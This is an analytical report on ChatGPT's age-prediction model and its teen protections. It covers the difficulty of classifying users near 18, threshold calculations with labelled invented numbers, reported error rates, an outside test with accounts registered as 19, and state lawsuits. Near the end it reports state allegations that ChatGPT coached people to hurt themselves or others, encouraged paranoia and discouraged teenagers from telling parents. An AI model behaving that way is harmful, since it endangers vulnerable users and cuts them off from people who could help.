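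The evaluators are also more cautious about behaviour in the full volume. Their strongest examples are facts legally tied to age, such as being on the electoral roll, which Australians can't fully join until they are 18. They treated app preferences and general browsing with caution unless other evidence supported them. They noted that providers typically combined account activity patterns with other signals or used them for early screening. They also warned that children and young people often have too small a digital footprint for inference to work well.

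The most useful evidence concerns users close to 18. One provider, Verifymy, inferred age from email domains, registration data and login patterns. The Age Check Certification Scheme reports that this worked well for identifying school-aged users, but results for people aged 16 to 19 often clustered near the threshold. Services using it typically discarded these borderline results and estimated the user's age from their face instead. Some providers and services set up a buffer zone, for example from 17.5 to 18.5, in which they didn't rely on inference.

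### Why users close to 18 are hardest to classify

A person's behaviour depends largely on their stage of life, which usually indicates whether they are under 18. Nearly all 13-year-olds are at school, for example, and hardly any 45-year-olds are still pupils. Stage of life is a less reliable guide around 18. Pupils in the same class turn 18 at different times of the year and go on doing the same homework at the same hours. A 17-year-old apprentice may already work office hours, while a 19-year-old student might live with their parents and study for exams.

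In the earlier invented example, 60% of all minors and 15% of all adults asked about homework, a likelihood ratio of 4. Among 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, the shares might be 60% and 50%. The ratio would then be 1.2, and the signal would barely change the estimate. Even five independent signals this weak would raise a probability of 50% only to about 71%, and real signals overlap, so they would raise it less.

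Collecting more of the same data can't make a model reliable at telling 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, because the two groups differ so little in what they write and do. A user might mention their birthday or upload a dated school certificate, but most conversations contain nothing so specific. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that age estimates from faces are also less effective at distinguishing 17 from 18.

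A single accuracy figure can hide the problem because most users of a general service are well over 18 and easy to classify. This example uses invented numbers and again assumes that 10% of users are minors.

| Age | Users | Correct | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 | 40 | 38 | 95% | 2 missed minors |
| 16–17 | 60 | 42 | 70% | 18 missed minors |
| 18–20 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 30 misclassified adults |
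| 21 and over | 800 | 792 | 99% | 8 misclassified adults |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% | 58 errors |

The company could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94%, even though its system would miss one minor in five and 48 of its 58 errors would affect the 160 users aged 16 to 20. A system that treated everyone as an adult would be right 90% of the time without identifying a single minor.

Overall accuracy depends on the users' ages as well as on the model. If there were 200 users aged 18 to 20 and only 700 older ones, the same model would be 91.3% accurate, though no worse at classifying any age group. Accuracy figures from different services are therefore comparable only if the companies report them by age, with separate results for users just below and just above 18.

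## How an uncertain estimate leads to teen protections

Because the model can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, OpenAI needs a rule for the many accounts whose users' ages are uncertain. The rule it published in January 2026 is somewhat ambiguous: when OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, "we default to a safer experience".

### From "under-18 experience" to "safer experience"

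In September 2025, OpenAI had been more specific, promising to "default to the under-18 experience" in such cases. Altman wrote the same day, "If there is doubt, we'll play it safe". In mid-December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) still promised "an U18 experience". At the launch a month later, the wording had changed to "a safer experience".

OpenAI didn't explain the change in wording, and it may not be significant. But the new phrase allows for a version of ChatGPT that is more cautious than the adult one and less restrictive than the teenage one, although Android Authority covered the launch as if there were only an under-18 category and an adult one. OpenAI could easily build such a version, because its main content filter for teenagers is a separate setting that adults can also switch on.

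An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Strong safety protections with ChatGPT for Teens*, a page for parents, contains a little evidence for a middle version. In the copy, stored in November 2026, OpenAI promises the teen safeguards to users who are "likely under 18" and then adds that, if it is not confident about a user's age, "we still default to a safer experience". The added sentence would be redundant if both groups got the same experience.

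The safer experience is most likely the teen one, because the evidence against a third version is stronger than the evidence for it. ChatGPT's age setting has only two categories, and OpenAI's undated comparison table, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, has one column for adults and one for teens. OpenAI has never described a third version.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's help page on age prediction did not mention low confidence. According to the page, ChatGPT for Teens switches on if ChatGPT predicts that an account "may belong to someone under 18". The word "may" suggests that OpenAI still doesn't require strong evidence.

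### Turning doubt into a threshold

To "play it safe" with a probability estimate, someone has to choose a threshold above which a user gets teen protections. The usual method is to compare the harm of treating a minor as an adult with the harm of treating an adult as a minor. OpenAI has published neither its threshold nor how it weighs these harms, so the calculation here applies standard decision theory to invented numbers.

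Let p be the estimated probability that the account holder is a minor. C_m is the cost of missing a minor, and C_a is the cost of restricting an adult. Treating the account as an adult's does harm only if the holder is a minor, so the expected cost is:

p × C_m

Treating it as a minor's does harm only if the holder is an adult, so the expected cost is:

(1 − p) × C_a

Teen protections are the better choice when the first cost is larger than the second. Solving for p gives the threshold:

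treat the account as a minor's if p > C_a ÷ (C_a + C_m)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the system picks the more likely answer. If missing a minor is four times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. At nine times it is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%.

The invented user who states an age of 19, asks about homework after school hours and has a new account was estimated to have a 50% chance of being a minor. If treating a minor as an adult has a loss of 4 and treating an adult as a minor has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for treating this user as an adult and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for treating them as a minor. The account therefore gets teen protections. It would still get them at 29%, the estimate after correcting for overlapping signals, even though the user would then be more than twice as likely to be an adult as a minor.

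A cautious system will, by design, restrict some people who are probably adults. Being restricted therefore doesn't mean that the model estimated a user was probably a minor. For example, a user with an estimated 29% chance of being a minor may still get teen protections, because a 71% chance of being an adult is too low to exempt them.

OpenAI's stated priorities set only loose limits on the real threshold. The company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom, so C_m should be larger than C_a and the threshold should be below 50%. But the priority can't be absolute, because then the threshold would be zero and everyone would get the teenage version until they proved their age. OpenAI doesn't do that, so it must accept some missed minors to spare adults inconvenience, and it hasn't said how many.

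The harm from a wrong estimate also depends on the rest of the product. OpenAI has nearly always mentioned the protective default together with a way for adults to prove their age, with good reason, since quick verification makes a mistake about an adult less harmful. Halving C_a in the example would lower the threshold from 20% to about 11%. C_a is much higher for an adult who can't or won't verify, but a single threshold doesn't account for this difference.

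C_m is the harm that teen protections would have prevented, so it depends on how well they work. If they prevented only half as much harm as OpenAI supposed, C_m would halve and the threshold in the example would rise to 33%. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. Such failures lower C_m and make it harder to justify restricting adults.

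A 13-year-old in the adult version of ChatGPT is presumably at more risk than someone a week short of 18. A more careful system would treat misclassifying the 13-year-old as the worse error, but OpenAI describes a model that estimates only whether someone is under 18.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose the model has scored 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors. The scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the accounts with a score of 30% belong to minors.

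| Estimated probability of being a minor | Accounts | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 750 | 15 | 735 |
| 10% | 110 | 11 | 99 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The company can now set any threshold without changing the model. The last column counts 4 points for each minor classified as an adult and 1 point for each adult classified as a minor.

| Threshold | Missed minors | Misclassified adults | Total cost |
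|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68 | 8 | 280 |
| 50% | 44 | 24 | 200 |
| 20% | 26 | 66 | 170 |
| 5% | 15 | 165 | 225 |
| 0% | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% identifies 18 more minors but restricts 42 more adults, or about 2.3 adults for each minor. If missing one minor is as bad as restricting four adults, this change reduces the total harm. By the same measure, lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% increases the total harm, because it identifies another 11 minors but restricts 99 more adults, or nine for each minor.

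Even at the best threshold, the system misses about a quarter of the minors, and 66 of the 140 accounts it puts in teen mode belong to adults. A sensible policy produces a large share of adults among the restricted accounts when few users are minors and missing a minor is a serious error. That share therefore doesn't prove that the model is bad or that OpenAI chose the wrong threshold.

The formula works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model gives a group of accounts a 50% chance of belonging to minors when only 15% do, a 20% threshold will apply teen protections to accounts that OpenAI didn't mean to include.

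### Do new users start in teen mode?

OpenAI's January sentence covers both low confidence and incomplete information. Low confidence applies to an account with a long but contradictory record, such as one that a parent and child share. Incomplete information seems to apply to a new account, which has almost no record of how its holder uses ChatGPT.

Under the threshold rule, a new user can get the adult version before the model has any signals about them. The best estimate at that point is the base rate, and an invented base rate of 10% is below the 20% threshold. The rule depends only on the estimate, even when the model has hardly any information about the user. Taken literally, the sentence would instead put every new user in teen mode until the model had enough information to classify them as adults.

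Among 1,000 new accounts, the literal policy would also restrict 900 adults to protect 100 minors. That makes sense only if missing a minor is more than nine times as bad as restricting an adult. The threshold is higher if some minors give their real age at sign-up, because they would already be in ChatGPT for Teens. If half of them did, 50 minors would remain among the other 950 accounts, and restricting all 950 would make sense only if missing a minor were more than 18 times as bad.

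Some companies have chosen anyway to default to the safer experience for everyone whose age they are unsure of. Discord, a messaging platform, announced that it would put all new and existing accounts on "teen-by-default" settings, according to Gizmodo's *Discord Will Now Treat Everyone Like a Teen*. Users would have to verify that they were adults to access age-restricted content.

ChatGPT doesn't seem to work this way. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts with a stated adult age stayed in the adult version for days. OpenAI's November help text describes accounts that move into ChatGPT for Teens after their holders "previously used the experience for adults". This is weaker evidence, because accounts from before January 2026 would have started in the adult version under any policy. OpenAI's undated table lists defaults for adults and teens, but none for people whose age OpenAI doesn't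 know.

The observed behaviour fits the threshold reading much better. A new user who states an adult age gets the adult version and keeps it unless the model detects evidence that they are a minor. The words "incomplete information" might refer to something narrower, such as an account with no date of birth. Or OpenAI may have meant them as a general promise of caution, and they describe its model badly. The tests rule out the claim that all new users start in teen mode, though tests by one organisation can't show that none do.

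A child who enters a false birth year is probably least protected in the first days or weeks of using ChatGPT, though parents could reasonably read the January sentence as a promise that their child is protected by default.

OpenAI has even less information about people who use ChatGPT without logging in, because they have no account history or age category. In a post for the same institute, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects logged-out teenagers and how easily a stuck pupil could get a full answer from a logged-out session. OpenAI describes age prediction only as something it runs on accounts.

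### What changes on the account

Once an account counts as under 18, ChatGPT automatically turns on the teen protections, on both free and paid personal plans. The user can keep the account and continue to ask questions, study and create things without verifying their age.

The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate app or model. A teenager therefore uses the same underlying AI as an adult, but with different instructions and filters.

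The content limits OpenAI named in January cover:

- gory or graphically violent material
- viral challenges that might tempt minors into something dangerous
- role play that is sexual, romantic or violent
- scenes of self-harm
- material that pushes extreme ideals of beauty or unhealthy diets, or that shames people for their bodies

ChatGPT applies most of these protections through a setting called "Reduce sensitive content". According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default for teen accounts, and teenagers can't turn it off. A linked parent may be able to turn it off, but the other protections stay in place. OpenAI also warns that the setting makes sensitive responses less likely but doesn't guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

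Other limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should take extra care with subjects including suicide, drugs and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The model should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role play with teenagers, even when it is not graphic. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager could notice that rule within minutes if they play fantasy games with ChatGPT, but might not notice anything for weeks if they mostly ask for recipes.

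Teen accounts have no ads on any plan. This benefits adults misclassified as teens on the free plan or the cheaper Go subscription, where they might otherwise see ads.

OpenAI also lists differences for teenagers in its other products. Safe search is on by default in its Atlas browser. Its video app, Sora, applies extra content filtering, doesn't recommend teenagers' accounts to adults, and turns infinite scroll off by default. Health data is an exception to this general caution, because eligible American teenagers can connect Apple Health and medical records to ChatGPT unless a linked parent turns the feature off.

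### Parental controls need a parent

Parental controls apply only after a parent or guardian and a teenager have linked their accounts, and either of them can send the invitation. A teen classification alone does not turn these controls on, so misclassifying an adult does not let someone else manage their account.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists many settings that a parent can change after linking accounts, including memory, voice, image generation, health data and the use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Nearly all of these features are on until the parent turns them off. Quiet Hours, which block access to ChatGPT at set times, are off until the parent sets them. Parents who link an account and change nothing therefore get less control than they might expect.

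Parents can't read their teenager's conversations. They may get a notification if trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI says these notifications can take a few hours to become available after the accounts are linked. Either side can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, the parent receives a notice and safety notifications stop.

Alerts to parents cover far fewer accounts than the content limits, which apply to every account classified as a minor's. In September 2025, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. But age prediction doesn't identify a user's parents. If the model correctly classifies a 15-year-old as a minor but the parents have never linked an account, the content limits apply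 and the family gets no alert.

### What August 2026 added

Much of ChatGPT for Teens already existed when OpenAI announced it, including parental controls, the ban on romantic role play, and Study Mode, which guides a student through a problem by asking questions. The launch put these under one name and added to them.

| Area | Before the launch | Added or changed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | Study Mode, quizzes, interactive diagrams | Homework reminders; Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode |
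| Relationships | No romantic or sexual role play | No romantic language, encouragement of emotional dependence, or hints of feelings or consciousness |
| Time | Break reminders in long sessions, Quiet Hours | More frequent break reminders |
| Images | Limits on sensitive content | A warning before some uploads of private or sensitive images |
| Alerts to linked parents | Self-harm and, from July, violent threats | Signs of an eating disorder |

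The break reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). The homework reminder suggests Study Mode when a user seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget in remarks quoted by The Next Web that the model "shouldn't call itself a friend".

The additions affect both C_a and C_m in the threshold formula. C_a went up because the study features are aimed at pupils and would only annoy most adults. If the new limits on emotional dependence work, C_m went up too, because a minor the model misses now loses more than before. OpenAI hasn't said whether it adjusted the threshold at the launch.

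### When the estimate changes

An account's first classification can change as new signals move the estimate. For the earlier user who states an age of 19, the same invented ratios give an estimate of about 8% on the first day, based on the stated age and the new account, so the user gets the adult version. After some weeks, there is enough activity to show that most of it falls after school hours, and the estimate rises to 20%, exactly on the threshold. When the user then starts asking about homework, the estimate jumps to 50% and the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens.

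Nothing about the user has changed, but the system now treats them as a minor. This corrects a mistake if they are 16 and have gone several weeks without teen protections, but it is a new mistake if they are 19.

When OpenAI moves users from the adult version of ChatGPT to the teen version, it tells them by email and with a verification prompt in ChatGPT instead of showing them the introduction that other teenagers get, according to its help page for ChatGPT for Teens. This makes sense because these users include every adult the model has newly misclassified, and a tour of the study tools would be of little use to those adults. OpenAI doesn't mention giving advance notice.

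An account near the threshold could switch repeatedly in and out of teen mode. With a 20% threshold, for example, a student's estimate might rise above it in exam season and fall below it in the holidays. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, such as moving an account into teen mode above 20% and out only below 10%. OpenAI hasn't said whether it does this.

### Turning 18

Teenagers also leave ChatGPT for Teens when they turn 18. In November 2026, OpenAI was still rolling out automatic moves to adult accounts. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the account holder receives a notice about a week before the protections end and a reminder on or shortly before the day. A linked parent also receives a notice.

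On the day a teen turns 18, ChatGPT turns off the teen protections, including the reduced sensitive content, and ends the link with the parent. The user's other settings stay the same. The user can turn the reduced-content setting back on, which restores only part of the earlier protection, or accept a new invitation from the parent.

OpenAI gives a week's warning before protections end and none before they begin, which is consistent with a company that would rather restrict an adult for too long than release a minor too early. But protections end at the right time only if OpenAI has the right age. If it relies on the stated birth date, a child who joined at 12 and claimed to be 13 will lose the protections at 17, a year early.

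It has become harder for teenagers to correct the mistake if they are identified as adults too soon. In September 2026, OpenAI told them they could select "I'm under 18" on a notice in ChatGPT and start verification. The November version of the page omits that option. OpenAI now tells them to check the age setting and verify if the option is available, but it also says the setting doesn't show the option for accounts already identified as 18 or older. A 17-year-old may therefore be able to correct the mistake during the week of notice but not afterwards.

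Parents can't verify a teenager's age on the teenager's behalf. They can only ask the teenager to do it, and a 17-year-old who has just gained access to the adult version may not want to give it up.

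## Minors classified as adults

OpenAI has not published how often its age model classifies minors as adults. The usual figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had classified users under 18 as adults about 12% of the time. In the most detailed outside test, that September, testers using accounts with a stated age of 19 spent a week telling ChatGPT that they were 13, and ChatGPT never moved the accounts out of the adult version.

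### The 12% figure

Outlets that repeated the Journal's figure worded it differently. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* puts the error rate at about 12% "at one point", and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts it at roughly 12% "at times". Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, gives 12% without a qualifier. "At one point" might refer to an early version of the model or a single bad test, while an unqualified 12% suggests a constant rate. The qualified wording is safer to rely on. According to Futurism, the Journal's information about the age system came from inside sources.

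According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. Any method that infers age from behaviour will make some errors, but the claim about industry standards is hard to check because companies publish few error rates. The closest thing to a public standard is Meta's settlement with US states, which sets limits of 10% for users aged 16 to 17 and 3% for those aged 13 to 15. A system that missed 12% of all users aged 13 to 17 would break at least one of those limits. However, the settlement doesn't apply to OpenAI and came five months after the reply.

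### From 12% to 12 million

About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, according to both Engadget and The Decoder. That would be about 11% of the 900 million weekly users whom OpenAI's staff mentioned in April. The multiplication is simple:

100 million minors × 0.12 = 12 million missed minors

Twelve million is a rough ceiling, not an estimate. The main reason is that minors who give their real age at sign-up go straight into ChatGPT for Teens, so the model's mistakes about them do little harm. Suppose half of the 100 million do this. (The real share is unknown.) The 12% could then mean two quite different things:

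| What the 12% measures | Minors in the adult version | Share missed among minors who claim to be adults |
|---|---|---|
| The model's errors on all minors, whatever age they stated | 6 million | 12% |
| Minors who still get the adult version after both the stated age and the prediction | 12 million | 24% |

On the first reading, the model would misclassify 12 million minors as adults, but 6 million of them stated their true age and have the teen protections anyway. On the second reading, the 12 million already excludes those who stated their true age, so the system would miss nearly one in four of the 50 million who lied.

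The true number could exceed even this ceiling. It is unclear how anyone arrived at the 100 million. If that figure counts only the minors whom OpenAI recognises, it is 88% of the total, so there would be about 114 million minors, of whom the model misses 14 million. The sample behind the 12% is also unknown. If OpenAI tested the model mostly on teenagers who had given their real age, the error rate for those who lie about it could be well above 12%.

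The reports also don't give the threshold at which the system missed 12% of minors, or the share of adults it misclassified at that threshold. In the earlier invented example, lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% cut the number of missed minors from 44 to 15 but misclassified more adults. The 12% might therefore come from a good model with a moderate threshold, or from a poor model that also restricts many adults.

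The figure also dates from March 2026 at the latest. OpenAI said at the launch that it would keep refining the model, so the error rate may have fallen since, but only OpenAI has the data to confirm that.

### A second figure of about 10%

The Financial Times reported on the same system later in March, and accounts of its story give a slightly different number. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports an error rate of about 10% in internal tests and concludes that the system could misclassify one user in ten. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives the error rate as "exceeding 10%".

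These reports might describe the same measurement as the Journal's, since 12% exceeds 10%. But the 10% could be an error rate for all users and the 12% an error rate for minors, in which case both could be correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the system misclassifies 12 of them. An overall error rate of 10% means 100 errors, so the other 88 must be misclassified adults, or just under 10% of the 900 adults. Anyone who multiplies the 10% by the number of minors is assuming that the error rate is the same for minors and adults, and the reports don't support that assumption.

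### How the errors affected adult mode

Both figures became public because of adult mode, OpenAI's plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Next Web, Altman announced the plan on X in October 2025 and wrote that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out of such conversations. The feature would have produced only text.

The post surprised Altman's staff, The Decoder reports. It came hours after OpenAI had introduced its council of eight outside experts. The council's role is to advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). When OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, but the company told them it planned to go ahead.

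The advisers objected that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would inevitably find a way to access them. One adviser, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". A better age model would not address emotional dependence among adults, and it would only partly prevent access by minors, since a teenager can borrow an adult's account.

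OpenAI first scheduled adult mode for December 2025 and then for the first quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's adult mode is coming* reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, confirmed the later date, but that the age-prediction system could still delay it. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that was a higher priority for more users. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company wanted to do long-term research on how erotic chats and attachment to a chatbot affect people before deciding.

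Errors in age prediction were one of several reasons OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode. Axios cites both OpenAI's concern about minors and investors' alarm after xAI's chatbot Grok generated child sexual abuse material. According to The Next Web, engineers had trouble filtering illegal scenarios out of the erotic text, and some investors thought the potential profit didn't justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The Financial Times based its story on anonymous sources, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, so it is hard to tell which reason mattered most.

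How much the 12% error rate mattered depends on whether adult mode would have required users to verify their age, and the reports disagree. Axios describes the plan as erotica for "verified adults". If everyone had to pass a selfie or ID check first, a missed minor would still have been locked out, and the relevant error rate would have been that of the check. But The Next Web writes that OpenAI's approach relied on age prediction instead of hard identity checks, in which case every missed minor could have had erotic chats. Engadget adds to the confusion by calling the system with the 12% error rate "age verification technology".

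Adult mode has not returned. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported in September that it had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content. Minors classified as adults therefore don't get an erotic chatbot for now. But they go without the content limits and reminders of ChatGPT for Teens, and they can see ads, as the Youth AI Safety Institute points out.

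### The test with accounts registered as 19

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens mostly on accounts with a stated age under 18. Those accounts got the teen version automatically, so the institute tested the age-prediction model separately, on several accounts with a stated age of 19.

Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats. They used the accounts during and after school hours. The topics included starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, school clubs, social media, wanting a driver's license and needing parents for lifts and permission. The testers asked for help with coursework from middle school, which American children attend from about age 11 to 14. They also said that they were 13 and in middle school.

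ChatGPT took the testers' apparent age into account in its replies. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written for Common Sense Media, quotes one reply: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." But none of the accounts moved into ChatGPT for Teens. The testers noticed no additional safeguards or limits on features, and ChatGPT never asked them to verify their age.

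A stated age of 19 should have made the test easier to pass, because it is weaker evidence of adulthood than a higher age. The accounts were also new, and their topics were extremely typical of a 13-year-old.

Still, the test has limitations. The institute doesn't say how many accounts it tested, and all of them were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The testers used ChatGPT both during and after school hours, which may have made the accounts look more like adults'. The testers were also presumably adults. If the model detected this from how they wrote or when they were active, it classified them correctly, and it might have classified a real 13-year-old differently. To avoid this problem, researchers would probably have to ask children to take part.

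Although the test used few accounts, it is good evidence that the system does not quickly and reliably identify new users who are minors, but it is poor evidence about what happens after a month. Suppose there were five accounts, and that the system catches 88% of minors like these within a week, which would match the Journal's 12%. If the accounts were independent, the chance of missing all five would be 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000. But they were not really independent, because the testers gave them similar personas and ran them from the same region, so a single blind spot could explain every failure. The system might also catch 88% of minors eventually but very few in their first week.

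Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection of children online, but ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that the organization also receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates. The Youth AI Safety Institute says it keeps complete editorial independence over its results. It showed OpenAI a draft before publication and corrected factual errors where it thought this was warranted.

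### OpenAI's response

OpenAI disputes the institute's findings in general, saying that the tests don't reflect how its teen safeguards work in practice. On age prediction, OpenAI's response in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) is that the system deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting the age a user states, and that it can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. In the meantime, OpenAI says, users get added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

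A delay of up to two weeks could explain the result, because the testers stopped after one week. Their test was therefore too short to support the institute's warning that teenagers who register as adults "may never get the Teens experience". A second test lasting a month would show whether OpenAI's explanation is correct.

But OpenAI's explanation also confirms the institute's main practical concern, that a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 might use ChatGPT for two weeks without the full teen protections. If a new account restarts the waiting period, a child who has been caught could open another account and get up to two more weeks.

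OpenAI's answer to Fried describes added protections that are stricter than the adult version's but looser than those in ChatGPT for Teens. These may be the "safer experience" that OpenAI promises in uncertain cases, although earlier evidence suggested that this was the teenage version. OpenAI didn't say what the protections are, or whether they apply to every new user or only to those the system already suspects of being minors.

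The testers didn't notice such protections, but they may still have been present. The institute was looking for a change in ChatGPT's behavior during the week, and there would have been none if the protections were on from the first day. A comparison with an adult's long-standing account might have revealed them.

Fowler argues that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving users access. A faster prediction rests on less evidence, so it will be wrong more often. OpenAI could compensate by lowering its threshold for new accounts, but it would then restrict more adults. The institute goes further and recommends treating everyone as underage until they verify that they are an adult. This would miss very few minors with accounts, but every adult would have to verify, a burden that age prediction was supposed to avoid.

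### Why an age in the chat may not reach the account

ChatGPT can tell a user about life at 13 while the same user's account counts as an adult's, probably because two separate systems are involved. OpenAI hasn't published how they are connected, so the following steps are a plausible reconstruction.

1. The user writes, "I'm 13." The language model that produces the replies receives this message together with the rest of the chat.
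2. It writes a reply that suits a 13-year-old, just as it would write a different recipe for someone who mentioned a nut allergy. This requires no decision about the account.
3. The age model works separately, on signals OpenAI describes as "linked to your account", such as general topics and times of use. If it receives only topic labels, "I'm 13 and my voice is breaking" might reach it as "health" or "puberty". The number 13 would be lost.
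4. The account changes only when the age model's estimate passes the threshold. The language model then gets the instructions and filters for teenagers.

The language model can use a user's age in a reply without passing it to the system that controls the account. The test accounts had ChatGPT's memory feature on, which lets the language model use facts from earlier chats, but the age-prediction model may not have access to those memories.

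There are good reasons not to reclassify an account because of one sentence, since an adult might be writing a story narrated by a child, pasting in a pupil's essay or lending their phone to a nephew. The sentence is still evidence, though. In the earlier invented example, a new user who stated an age of 19 had an estimated 8% chance of being a minor, or odds of about 1 to 12. A signal only three times as common among minors as among adults would raise the estimate to a threshold of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If 6% of minors and 0.2% of adults wrote that they were 13 in a given week, the likelihood ratio would be 30, and the estimate would rise to 71%.

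A model that used the testers' messages and weighted them sensibly should therefore have raised its estimate that the testers were minors well before the end of the week, particularly since they repeated their age and discussed other topics that supported it. Either the age model doesn't receive such statements as input, it gives them very little weight, or it hadn't yet scored the accounts. OpenAI's answer to Fried fits the last two explanations, but it doesn't rule out the first.

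OpenAI could reduce the problem without rushing decisions about accounts. The language model could apply the rules for teenagers within a chat as soon as a user credibly says they are 13, while the age model keeps collecting evidence. If the user is an adult writing fiction, they would lose a little freedom in that chat but not in the rest of their account.

The Youth AI Safety Institute warns that the mismatch could falsely reassure families. A parent who sees ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old may conclude that the teen protections are on. The age setting is a much better guide, because it shows how the account is classified.

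### Logged-out users and children under 13

Any error rate measured on accounts leaves out people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The language model could still adapt its responses to a logged-out user who mentions being 13, but OpenAI would have no account to move into ChatGPT for Teens.

For logged-out sessions, OpenAI can do little more than apply one set of rules to everyone. If it applies the rules for teenagers, adults can log in to get the full version, but if it applies the rules for adults, a teenager whom the model has correctly identified can get around the classification by logging out. Parental controls probably have the same gap, because a parent links to the teenager's account, not the browser.

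OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but the model's only cutoff is 18. Even when it correctly classifies a 10-year-old who claimed to be an adult as a minor, the child ends up in a product meant for ages 13 to 17.

Nobody has published how many such children use ChatGPT, but there are probably many. In a 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, and 40% of all children in that age range mentioned ChatGPT. The institute doesn't give separate figures for those under 13.

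A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 does not get a gentler version of ChatGPT than older teenagers do. The institute compared accounts with stated ages of 13 and 17 and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but according to the institute, sign-up does not verify this. The institute also found that OpenAI addresses the American law protecting the online privacy of children under 13 only by stating that ChatGPT is not intended for them.

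To keep younger children out, OpenAI would need a second estimate with a cutoff at 13. This might be easier in some respects than estimating whether a user is under 18, because primary-school children write very differently from adults. But it would be hard to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, for the same reason it is hard to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

### The states' lawsuits

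As of October 14, 2026, a week after Common Sense Media published its results, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia were suing OpenAI in separate cases. They allege that the company violated state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends.

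The allegations in Levy's account concern how ChatGPT treats children, and none is specifically about failing to identify minors, but OpenAI's answer depends on identifying them. OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. It said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards to reduce their exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content.

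OpenAI can cite those safeguards in its defence only if the teenager in question received them. If a state can show that a child was harmed while using the adult version, OpenAI would have to explain why the child was using it. OpenAI could answer that the child had lied about their age, but the state could respond that OpenAI introduced age prediction because children do that.

OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. The company can calculate such figures only for users it believes are teenagers, so if it counted by account, the figures leave out minors classified as adults. Those minors may use ChatGPT quite differently, since a teenager who lied to get the adult version may well have wanted it for something other than homework.

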